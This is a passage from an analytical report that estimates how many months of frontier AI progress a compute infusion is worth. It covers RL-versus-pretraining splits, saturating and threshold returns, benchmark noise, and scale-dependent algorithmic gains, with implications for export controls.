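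The developer at 1% gains 2.9 months more from the best split than the one at 25%, but those months don't come from the new chips. It could have had them without any infusion by moving 24 of its original 100 units from pretraining to RL. An analyst who credits all 14.2 months to the infusion is partly measuring how badly the developer used its old compute. (The formula also fails for a developer with almost no RL, because the logarithm implies a limitless gain from the first few chips.)

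Ord makes a similar argument about how much compute RL gains require. When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 units, or about 9%. When RL and pretraining use equal amounts, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, which is 5.5 times as much. Both increases yield a gain of 2.8 months. In the equal case, a developer that used the nine extra units for pretraining instead would gain 8.4 months.

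### How much leading developers spend on RL

DeepSeek's early reasoning models used little RL compute. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company trained R1-Zero, a version that learned to reason through RL alone, on 512 chips for about 198 hours, or about 101,000 chip-hours. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this at 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute.

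Chip-hours overstate RL's share of the arithmetic, because RL spends much of its time generating attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Epoch AI assumes that developers get 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed in pretraining and 5% to 20% in RL. At the midpoints, an hour of RL does half as much arithmetic as an hour of pretraining, so R1-Zero's 3.75% in chip-hours would be about 1.9% in FLOP. This changes the estimate of a developer's starting RL share, but not the multiple m if the developer triples its RL chips.

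By July 2025, at least one company, xAI, seemed to have gone well past 25%. A chart in its launch video for Grok 4 suggested that the model had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In October, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that level but were probably close. Developers rarely disclose these shares, so the current figures are uncertain.

OpenAI's record looks at first like evidence against low returns to RL. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. It attributes 18 months of improvement to RL and other post-training. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, and it expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it could scale up post-training productively.

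But Ord's exponent can account for much of this. Ord estimates that by October 2025 the industry had increased RL compute about a millionfold, while at most doubling the total cost of training. With an exponent of 1/3, a millionfold increase in RL compute is worth two orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. That is 16.8 months of progress at the baseline pace, or 13.5 months at the faster pace since April 2024. Longer reasoning and better methods could easily account for the rest. Developers can't repeat the increase, because another millionfold rise would multiply the total cost of training by about a million.

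### Epoch AI's reply

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* questioned both the RL estimate and the importance of inference costs. It agreed with Ord that when a model can solve a task by reasoning for longer, extra inference is often a more efficient use of compute than extra RL. But RL also lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference, and a comparison of slopes on one mathematics test leaves out that benefit.

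Epoch AI also thought the data were too limited for a firm conclusion. OpenAI's charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axes, and outsiders can't see details of the training that might affect the slope. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient in 2024, when RL was a small part of its training costs. It has probably improved its methods since then, partly by creating better and more varied tasks for models to practise on.

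Epoch AI illustrated how much methods matter with an experiment by Khatri and colleagues, in which one RL recipe had more than twice the slope of another. If every developer could double its slope relative to Ord's estimate, the exponent of RL would rise to 2/3. Ten times the RL compute would then be worth 5.6 months, and the best RL share would rise from 25% to 40%. However, the experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3, and the better recipe was also heading for a higher maximum score, which may explain some of its extra slope.

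Epoch AI's other objection was that the cost of inference for a fixed level of capability falls quickly, by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, though it did so in just eight months.

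Falling costs make an advantage in inference temporary. A tenfold reduction takes ln(10) / ln(5) = 1.43 years, or 17 months, if costs fall fivefold a year, and 12 months if they fall tenfold. A 10× infusion of inference compute therefore lets a developer run an existing system at a scale it could otherwise afford only 12 to 17 months later. The 5.6 months in the first table instead measures how much the extra inference raises capability.

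### Each RL recipe has its own ceiling

The exponents assume that RL gains continue at a steady rate per order of magnitude. Khatri and colleagues tested how RL gains change with compute in a project that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one chip. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and regularly tested it on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of the training set. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

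R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- R is the share of attempts that succeed after the model has trained with RL compute C.
- R₀ is the success rate before RL begins.
- A is the ceiling, the success rate that the model would approach with unlimited RL compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain.
- B sets how steep the curve is. With a higher B, the model makes most of its gain over a narrower range of compute.

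The share of the possible gain that a model has made, (R − R₀) / (A − R₀), depends only on B and the ratio of C to C_mid. When B is 1, a model at C_mid has made 50% of the gain. Ten times the compute raises the share to 1 / (1 + 0.1), or 91%. Another tenfold increase raises it to 1 / (1 + 0.01), or 99%, only 8 points more.

| Starting compute | B | Share of the gain at the start | After a 3× infusion | After a 10× infusion |
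|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of C_mid | 1 | 9% | 23% | 50% |
| C_mid | 1 | 50% | 75% | 91% |
| Ten times C_mid | 1 | 91% | 97% | 99% |
| A tenth of C_mid | 2 | 1% | 8% | 50% |
| C_mid | 2 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Ten times C_mid | 2 | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

Khatri and colleagues' best recipe had a B of about 2.0, so the rows with B at 2 are closer to what they measured. At that steepness, an infusion adds a lot of capability around the midpoint and very little beyond it.

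Flawed test questions can't fully explain these ceilings, because changing the training method moved them. The clearest case is a fix for numerical precision. In large RL runs, some chips generate attempts while others update the model. Their software differs, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL is very sensitive to that mismatch. Khatri and colleagues used more precise, 32-bit arithmetic in the model's final layer, and the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Repeated runs of their final recipe suggest that the error in a fitted ceiling is only about 0.02 either way.

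Under the fitted curve, no amount of compute would have taken the less precise version to 0.61. A developer in that position needs the fix more than chips, and the baseline formula would credit it with months it could not get. The fix isn't always so valuable, though. When Khatri and colleagues removed it from their final recipe, which had other safeguards, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well.

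Other changes also raised the ceiling, including using larger training batches and allowing up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of about 14,000. The longer attempts slowed progress at first but improved results later. A larger model helped even more. Llama 4 Scout, which activates 17 billion parameters at a time and has many more in total, overtook the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute. A developer that reaches the ceiling on one model can therefore still use an infusion to pretrain a bigger one.

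### Straight lines and S-curves

Companies training larger models have reported steadier returns. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes gains that were linear in the logarithm of RL compute over thousands of training steps. Meta reports the same pattern on the problems it used to train Muse Spark, and smooth improvement on problems left out of training.

These reports don't rule out a ceiling, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and another on a mixture of mathematics and programming. After 200 steps, they fitted a straight line and an S-curve to each model's scores. Both shapes explained more than 99% of the variation on average, and it was often hard to tell them apart.

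Cheng and colleagues then continued the training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the model trained on the mixture began to level off, and the S-curve predicted its average score better. Predictions were reliable on mathematics tests but less so for programming and planning.

A doubling of compute is too small to show what a large infusion would do. For example, an S-curve with B at 1 and a straight line tangent to it at the midpoint both reach about 67% of the possible gain after a doubling from that point. After a 3× infusion, the line gives 77% and the curve 75%. After a 10× infusion, the line gives 108%, which is impossible, and the curve gives 91%.

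In their longest tests, Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and correctly predicted the result at 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, they extrapolated from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, a factor of 2.8. The evidence therefore covers roughly a 3× infusion of RL compute, and the value of a 10× infusion still depends on which curve shape the analyst chooses.

### How pretraining changes the returns to RL

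The 75-to-25 split assumes that the return to RL doesn't depend on the amount of pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with chess, which let them repeat the whole training process cheaply. They pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on human games, showed them examples of reasoning about moves, and then used RL on chess puzzles. A model got a reward only if it found every move in the solution. Their law for the success rate is

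R = f(L) + s × [log₁₀(C_RL) − log₁₀(C_ref)]

Here L is the model's loss after pretraining, C_RL is RL compute, C_ref is a fixed reference amount, and s is the gain from each tenfold rise in RL compute. Models with lower pretraining loss did better at the same RL compute. The slope s also rose with the amount of pretraining text (recorded games), so extra RL gave larger gains to models pretrained on more text.

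According to this law, the best RL share rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. We can use these shares to check Ord's exponent without OpenAI's charts. At the best split, the relative exponent equals RL compute divided by pretraining compute. A 20% share gives 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, and a 28% share gives 0.28 / 0.72 = 0.39. Ord's 1/3 falls between these values, which would make 10× RL compute worth 2.1 to 3.3 months.

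The agreement may be partly luck. The largest budget in the calculation was 10^21 FLOP, at least 10,000 times less than a frontier run, and a chess puzzle is a much narrower task than most work people give to language models. But Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. Versions with more pretraining improved faster during RL and reached higher scores after it. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes a similar result for a commercial programming model from the company Cursor, where lowering the pretraining loss improved performance after RL.

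*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason for the link. It models a simple learner that is rewarded only when it makes several correct decisions in a row. At 50% accuracy per decision, the learner completes a sequence of six only 1.6% of the time, so it rarely receives any feedback. At 90% accuracy, it succeeds 53% of the time and learns much faster. Earlier training that raises accuracy therefore makes RL compute more productive.

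In the same model, pretraining also limits how much RL can reduce error. The error that remains after unlimited RL falls with the square root of the amount of pretraining data, so ten times the data cuts it by a factor of about 3.2. In chess, the best RL share rose with the budget, but Patel and colleagues find that it can also rise and then fall. It also depends on how many errors are in the worked examples the learner sees before RL. A developer therefore can't safely apply the best share from small experiments to a much larger run.

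There is also some evidence that RL mainly makes models more reliable at things they could already do. In the chess experiments, RL clearly raised the chance of solving a puzzle on the first attempt. For the larger models, it had little effect on the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, and more pretraining often raised that chance more. Cheng and colleagues often found that RL raised a model's first-attempt score but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts.

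The pattern has exceptions. On a planning task that the original model almost never solved, RL raised first-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. An infusion of RL compute can therefore extend what a model can do, but the gain depends heavily on the task and the starting model.

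## When the shape of the curve changes the number of months

If the developer and the frontier follow the same returns curve, measuring a compute infusion in months of progress removes much of the apparently large difference in its value under log-linear, saturating and threshold returns. Where the curve flattens, new chips add less capability, but the frontier also takes longer to gain the same amount, and the two effects can cancel exactly. The derivation below is original to this report.

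### Why the shape can drop out

Suppose capability is h(E), where E is effective compute and h is any function that always rises. Suppose also that the frontier's effective compute grows at a steady rate G, so that after t years it is e^(G × t) times as large. An infusion of m takes a developer from h(E₀) to h(m × E₀). The frontier makes the same gain while its own effective compute rises from E₀ to m × E₀:

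e^(G × t) = m, so t = ln(m) / G years

The function h does not appear in the answer. With the baseline slope of 0.168 and frontier pace of 0.55, G is 0.55 / 0.168 = 3.274, so effective compute grows about 26-fold a year. A 10× infusion is then worth 12 × 2.303 / 3.274 = 8.4 months and a 3× infusion 4.0 months, as before. The straight line is now used only to estimate G, and an analyst who can estimate G from the growth of compute and algorithmic efficiency doesn't need it.

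The loss law is a good test because its returns clearly diminish. If we read C in that law as effective compute, a 10× infusion multiplies the reducible loss by 0.70, and a year of frontier growth multiplies it by 26.4^(−0.155), or 0.60. The infusion is worth ln(0.70) / ln(0.60) = 0.70 years, or 8.4 months. It reduces loss twice as much for a developer at 10^24 FLOP as for one at 10^26, but both gain 8.4 months.

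The general formula at the start of the report divides by a fixed pace g, but on a curved scale the frontier's pace changes as it climbs. The gain and the pace therefore have to come from the same stretch of the curve. Suppose the developer is at 10^24 FLOP and the frontier is at 10^26. The developer's 10× infusion cuts its loss by 0.061, while the frontier will cut its own by only 0.040 over the next year. Dividing the first by the second gives about 18 months, more than twice the right answer.

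The result also weakens the objection that no capability index is a true interval scale, because stretching the index changes h, which has dropped out of the calculation. G remains uncertain. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 1 to 50, a range consistent with the estimates by Ho and colleagues, a 10× infusion is worth between 5 and 17 months.

Some evidence supports the simplifying assumption that one quantity drives capability. Zhang and colleagues broke down the scores of thousands of open models on six benchmarks into components. Three components explained about 95% of the variation, and only the first rose clearly with pretraining compute.

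### Thresholds change the spread

We can treat threshold returns, where capability rises only in steps, in the same way. Suppose the steps are one order of magnitude of effective compute apart. A 3× infusion covers log₁₀(3), or 0.48, of that distance. If the developer is equally likely to be anywhere between two steps, it has a 48% chance of crossing one. The frontier takes 8.4 months to move up a step, so a crossing is worth 8.4 months, and the infusion is worth 0.48 × 8.4 = 4.0 months on average.

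| Orders of magnitude between steps | Chance that 3× crosses a step | Months if it does | Average months | Standard deviation, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 48% | 8.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 24% | 16.9 | 4.0 | 7.2 |

Uneven spacing doesn't change the average either, because a step after a long flat stretch is rarer but took the frontier longer to reach. But the risk grows with the spacing. When steps are two orders of magnitude apart, three out of four developers get nothing from a 3× infusion.

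Someone who cares about many skills faces much less of this risk. If 100 skills have steps at unrelated points, the standard deviation of their average is 0.4 months, compared with 4.2 for a single skill. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* suggests that software tasks partly fit this pattern. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

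The average of 4.0 months assumes that nobody knows where the steps are. A developer just short of a known step, or a government that suspects one, should use the distance to that step instead. A 3× infusion has a close to 100% chance of crossing a step that is a factor of two away, and a close to zero chance of crossing one that is a factor of five away.

### Noise near a ceiling

A ceiling on a test's score makes the number of months much harder to measure, though it doesn't change the true number. On the logistic scale described earlier, a test's score s rises with capability at the rate α × s × (1 − s), where α is the test's steepness. The product s × (1 − s) is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, which is 5.3 times smaller. The same error in the score therefore produces a 5.3 times larger error in capability, and in months, at 95% than at 50%.

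On WinoGrande, which has a steepness of 1, an error of one percentage point equals about 0.9 months at a score of 50% and 4.6 months at 95%. A two-point error near 95% would be larger than the whole value of a 10× compute infusion. A test twice as steep would halve both figures in months.

The penalty is smaller if the only noise comes from the limited number of questions, which shrinks near the top of the scale. With 500 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points at a score of 50% and 1.0 point at 95%. These convert to 2.0 and 4.5 months, a ratio of 2.3. Other errors may not shrink near the top. Ho and colleagues note that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the supporting software and the amount of inference compute. The curve is just as flat near zero, so small score errors on a test that is far too hard also become large errors in months.

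METR can measure a model's time horizon well when its tasks include some that the model can do and some that it can't. In 2026, it was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For the later Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

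The Opus 4.5 interval spans a factor of 11, or 3.5 doublings, which is over a year of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. A 10× infusion gives only about 1.5 to 2.1 doublings, depending on the slope estimate. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

METR (2026) found that uncertainty about how long each task takes a person probably inflates the time horizons of the most capable models. One approach suggests reducing those horizons by about 30%, though the right correction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. At the current doubling time, a 30% cut equals 1.9 months and a 60% cut equals 4.8 months. If only the frontier model's horizon needs correcting, an uncorrected comparison with a weaker model would overstate the gap by that much. The obvious remedy is to use newer and harder tasks, as Kinniment and colleagues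 do, but METR has to keep making them.

### When the result fails

The cancellation holds only if better algorithms work like extra compute. An algorithm that makes every chip twice as productive does, but one that raises the highest attainable capability does not.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examines how low the loss of small language models could go if compute were unlimited but the training text were fixed at 200 million tokens. With the usual training method, larger models eventually memorised the text and got worse, so a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million. Much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorising by keeping the parameters small, let the loss keep falling as models grew, towards an estimated floor of 3.43.

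Averaging the predictions of many separately trained small models lowered the loss floor to 3.34, and tuning the models for averaging lowered it to 3.27. Averaging just three models gave a loss below 3.43. A developer that knows only how to train a single model can't reach a loss of 3.30 with this text, however many chips it receives. If the frontier is already at 3.30, no value of m closes the gap, and ln(m) / G is wrong.

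The experiment was very small, but the text shortage it simulates could become real. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by 3% while compute for pretraining grows fourfold. A developer with plenty of unused text is much closer to the simple case.

RL has both kinds of improvement. Khatri and colleagues found that PipelineRL, a method that leaves chips idle less often, reached a similar ceiling with less compute, so it worked much like an infusion. Changing the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into model updates, raised the ceiling.

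Researchers don't fully agree on which changes raise the ceiling and which mainly improve efficiency. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) treats the loss function and numerical precision mainly as matters of efficiency, while Khatri and colleagues measured higher ceilings from changes to both. A change's effect may depend on the rest of the recipe, since their precision fix made little difference once other safeguards were in place.

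Pretraining and RL also have different exponents, so a developer's total compute doesn't determine its capability unless it splits that compute between them in roughly the same proportions as frontier developers do. A fixed relative exponent only changes the multiple that goes into the formula, but a ceiling that depends on the other kind of compute is harder to handle. Shen and colleagues estimated ceilings for ten RL runs on chess models with 20 million parameters, ranging from 0.12 to 0.47. In a linear fit, pretraining loss explained 90% of the variation in these ceilings. A badly pretrained model in that group would not gain the number of months that the formula predicts, however much RL compute it received.

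Algorithms may also help large training runs more than small ones, in which case the developer and the frontier are no longer on the same curve. Zhang and colleagues' data provide weak evidence of this. They estimated the best attainable score at each level of pretraining compute, then checked whether later models exceeded it. These best scores barely changed on four of six benchmarks. On hard mathematics they rose, but mostly at the high-compute end.

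If better methods add little on the four stable benchmarks, G there comes almost entirely from physical compute. With physical compute growing fivefold a year, a 10× infusion would be worth about 17 months, twice the baseline. The evidence covers only open models over a short period, so the 17-month figure is best treated as an illustration of how G can differ between subjects.

### When the frontier speeds up

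The formula also fails when the frontier's growth rate changes, for a simpler reason. The infusion is still worth the time the frontier needs to multiply its effective compute by m, but that time depends on the starting date. At Ho and colleagues' two rates, with the slope held at 0.168, a 10× infusion was worth 13.2 months before April 2024 and 6.7 months afterwards. A developer far behind the frontier might therefore skip 13 months of the frontier's history and still gain less than 7 months at the frontier's present pace.

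Progress appears to have accelerated again more recently. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that its pace has roughly doubled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the estimate has a comparison period of March 2024 to October 2025 and an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. If the whole increase came from faster growth in effective compute, a 10× infusion would now be worth 3.4 months (range 2.2 to 5.2) instead of 6.7. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

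The acceleration could have happened without lowering the number of months. A higher k would also make the index rise faster, but it would raise the developer's gain in the same proportion.

Capability scores alone can't distinguish a higher k from faster growth in effective compute. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast as before, which is compatible with either explanation. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through RL, and some from AI adding to research labour.

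### Equal months can have very different value

Eight months of progress may be worth a great deal to one user and almost nothing to another, again depending on the shape of the curve. In July 2026, Fogelson and colleagues, including the three researchers behind the "meek models" argument, worked out when a richer developer's advantage disappears in the long run.

As in that argument, one developer keeps a fixed budget and the other keeps increasing its spending. Both start with effective compute C₀, which grows by a factor of a each year for the slower developer and b for the faster. P(C) is the performance that effective compute C produces on some metric, and it never falls as C rises. Fogelson and colleagues call the metric "meek" if the gap after t years, P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀), shrinks to zero as t grows, and "mighty" if it doesn't.

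On any metric with an upper limit, the difference between the two developers must shrink towards zero, whatever the shape of the curve, because both keep rising towards the same limit.

A metric without an upper limit can be meek or mighty, depending on how fast it grows compared with log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The logarithms of the two developers' compute are t × ln(b) + ln(C₀) and t × ln(a) + ln(C₀). The difference between them grows every year, but their ratio settles at ln(b) / ln(a). Taking a second logarithm turns that ratio into a difference, so the gap in log log C settles at a fixed size. A metric that grows more slowly than log log C is meek, and one that grows as fast or faster is mighty, provided that its slope against log log C eventually stops switching between rising and falling.

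For example, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that hardware improves 1.36-fold a year, algorithms improve 2.8-fold, and the frontier's spending grows threefold. At those rates, the slower developer's effective compute grows 3.8-fold a year and the frontier's grows 11.4-fold.

| Metric | Upper limit? | Long-run gap |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers on a fixed test | Yes | Shrinks to zero |
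| Square root of log log C | No | Shrinks to zero |
| log log C | No | Settles at 0.60 |
| Capability index that is linear in log C, with k at 0.168 | No | Widens by 0.18 units a year |
| Time horizon, as a power of C | No | Widens exponentially |

Log log C grows extremely slowly, rising by only 0.69 as C goes from 10^25 to 10^50 FLOP. Most common unbounded metrics grow faster than that, so the practical question is usually whether the thing people care about has a limit. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the classification stays the same if both developers' compute grows more slowly, as a power of time, although the gaps then take longer to close.

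One ability can have metrics of both kinds. A chess engine's chance of beating a human champion can't exceed 100%, and a cheap smartphone can now run an engine good enough to win. But an engine's strength relative to other engines may keep rising for a long time. Similarly, an engineer who checks an AI's code every few hours mainly wants fewer errors between checks and will eventually notice little difference between models, while an engineer who wants to hand over ever longer projects will keep noticing a difference.

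A metric can level off even if it has no theoretical limit. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that playing strength in some board games eventually stops rising with inference compute, and that time horizons show sharply diminishing returns to inference compute. The advantage from extra inference could therefore be temporary, while the advantage from extra training lasts.

### A smaller gap in scores and a longer lag

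A slower developer can fall further behind in time while catching up in scores. Fogelson and colleagues assume that the slower developer and the frontier both start at GPT-4's level in March 2023. The slower developer then follows the same path at about 0.55 times the frontier's speed, which is ln(3.8) / ln(11.4). After t years it has the capability that the frontier had after 0.55 × t years, so its lag is 0.45 × t years and grows by 5.4 months every year. The choice of metric doesn't affect the lag, just as it doesn't affect the value of an infusion.

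The scores look very different. The table applies the paper's stylised trend, in which the frontier's time horizon doubles every seven months, to tasks that take a person one hour.

| Years since GPT-4 | Frontier's success rate | Slower developer's success rate | Gap, points | Lag, months | Time horizons, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 30% | 22 | 11 | 1.1 and 0.4 |
| 4 | 89% | 56% | 33 | 22 | 11 and 1.3 |
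| 6 | 98% | 80% | 19 | 32 | 123 and 5 |
| 10 | 99.97% | 97% | 3 | 54 | 14,000 and 68 |

Between years 4 and 10, the gap in success rates falls from 33 points to 3 while the lag more than doubles. Someone who looked only at the test would conclude that the slower developer had nearly caught up. The gap also widens before it narrows, so early data can suggest the opposite of the long-run result. (Time horizons have recently grown much faster than this trend, so the dates are only illustrative.)

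At these growth rates, a 10× infusion is worth 12 × 2.303 / ln(11.4) = 11.3 months to the slower developer, whenever it arrives. It would raise the success rate on one-hour tasks from 30% to 52% in year 2, and from 97.4% to 99.0% in year 10. But the year-10 infusion would lengthen the time horizon from 68 hours to about 209, a far larger increase in hours than the year-2 infusion would bring.

The lag keeps growing after the infusion. At 5.4 months a year, it would return to its previous size in about 2.1 years, unless the developer's own spending also started to grow.

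### What this means for export controls

Fogelson and colleagues conclude that the effect of export controls depends on whether improvements in a capability always matter. If they do, restricting a rival's compute can keep the rival behind for as long as the difference in growth continues. If improvements matter little beyond some limit, the controls only delay the rival, which will eventually get close enough as long as it still benefits from some exponential improvement in hardware or algorithms.

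That condition could hold less well than the model assumes. Frontier companies may keep some of their improvements secret, and a country under export controls may get better hardware more slowly. Either would lengthen the delay, but the delay would be permanent only if the rival's progress stopped. But the frontier's spending may stop growing exponentially if revenue doesn't keep up, which would narrow the compute gap.

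A compute infusion shortens the delay by ln(m) / G for both bounded and unbounded capabilities. For a bounded capability, such as reproducing a known software flaw, a government deciding whether to allow the infusion therefore has to consider what defenders could do with those months. The months matter a great deal if defenders could fix the flaw in that time, but the infusion changes little if they wouldn't use the time. For an unbounded capability, the infusion makes the recipient more capable at every later date than it would otherwise have been.

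Even when the curve is bounded, a small lead can matter in competition. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a contract may go to whichever model is best, however small its lead. Two developers whose models score 99.0% and 99.9% on a test have almost converged, but the second could still win every contract.

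## Whether compute and algorithms can stand in for each other

Effective compute treats a better algorithm as equivalent to multiplying the amount of compute by a fixed factor, so an algorithm that halves the compute needed for a small training run should do the same for a huge one. The finding that the shape of the returns curve doesn't affect the value of an infusion measured in months relies on this assumption. The finding fails if some algorithms help large runs more than small ones, and it is incomplete if a developer uses part of its compute to look for better algorithms.

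### Retraining old models beside a modern one

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption directly. The team includes all three researchers behind the "meek models" argument. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms made pretraining about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and the team wanted to know which inventions were responsible.

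The researchers began with a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. Most of the modern components saved less than half the compute. For example, a newer way of encoding the position of words reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function reduced it by a factor of 1.17. The gains also overlapped. The separate gains from four components multiply to 3.55×, but when the researchers reverted all four together, the difference was only 1.33×.

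They then trained models of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see how the gains change with scale. One series used the modern Transformer and another used the LSTM, the type of network that the Transformer displaced after 2017. With C as training compute in FLOP, the fitted loss laws were:

- Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093 / 0.067), or C^1.39. Each tenfold rise in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies the ratio of LSTM compute to Transformer compute by 10^0.39, or about 2.4. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, and 29 times as much at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating these trends to 2017 compute levels gives a ratio of about 77.

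The effect of the four smaller components was much more like that of adding chips. A Transformer without them had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern model's 0.093.

### The balance between model size and text

The other large gain that grew with scale came from changing how developers divided their compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised spending most of any extra compute on a larger model and little on more text. In 2022, the Chinchilla paper found that the two should grow about equally.

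Gundlach and colleagues worked out what the older advice would cost if the Chinchilla law is right. Their formula gives the following gains from switching to the newer advice:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from switching |
|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.2× |
| 10^22 | 3.4× |
| 10^24 | 18× |
| 10^26 | 130× |

A developer that still followed the older advice would waste much of an infusion. Going from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP would raise its effective compute only 4.1-fold, because the penalty for the bad balance grows from 7.3× to 18×. It is unclear how many developers ever followed that advice closely, so the table is a better guide to how much compute the mistake could waste than to how much developers actually wasted.

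### The gap between large and small training runs

For a 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the extrapolated gains are 352× from the move to Transformers, 3.7× from the better balance and 2.6× from everything else. Together they come to about 3,360×. At 10^16 FLOP, the same inventions are worth only about 20×. Over the 11 years, that is a gain of 2.1× a year at the larger scale and 1.3× a year at the smaller one. (Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quotes higher figures, 21,400× and 155×, from an earlier version of the research, which used different dates and a different small scale.)

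The 3,360× estimate depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the scaling trends must hold for about five more orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller, the estimate falls to 485×, and if it is 25% larger, the estimate rises to 35,860×. Researchers have also spent far more effort scaling Transformers than scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

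The gains from other inventions may also grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2× gain for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought cites one estimate of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and another of 20× at 10^20. The estimates differ in size, but in both the gain rises with compute.

Optimisers are the rules that adjust a model's parameters during training, and evidence is mixed on whether the advantage of newer ones grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap between an old optimiser and a modern one hardly changed with scale. But *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes new optimisers whose advantage over the standard one grew with scale, to about 1.4×.

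Better training text may work the other way. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Newer text was equivalent to using 12.0× the compute, and newer recipes to using 3.7×. Measured together, the two raised efficiency 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years, much less than the 44× expected from multiplying the separate gains.

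Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering of text matters less for large models, which have room to learn from messier text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but eventually did harm as compute grew. If so, a developer that had perfected its filtering on small models would have to change it to make full use of a compute infusion.

### The same question as a change in the slope k

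Ho and colleagues write capability as k × ln(F) + b, where F is training compute. They acknowledge that an algorithm may raise k instead of b, in which case the compute needed for a given capability falls faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21.

Suppose an old recipe has a slope of 0.12, a new one has a slope of 0.168, and the two perform equally well at 10^21 FLOP. To match the new recipe at compute F, the old one needs more compute by a factor of

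(F / 10^21)^(0.168 / 0.12 − 1)

That factor is 1 at 10^21 FLOP, 6.3 at 10^23 and 40 at 10^25, so no single efficiency multiplier describes the new recipe. With the frontier gaining 0.55 units a year, a 10× infusion is worth 6.0 months of frontier progress to a developer using the old recipe and 8.4 months to one using the new.

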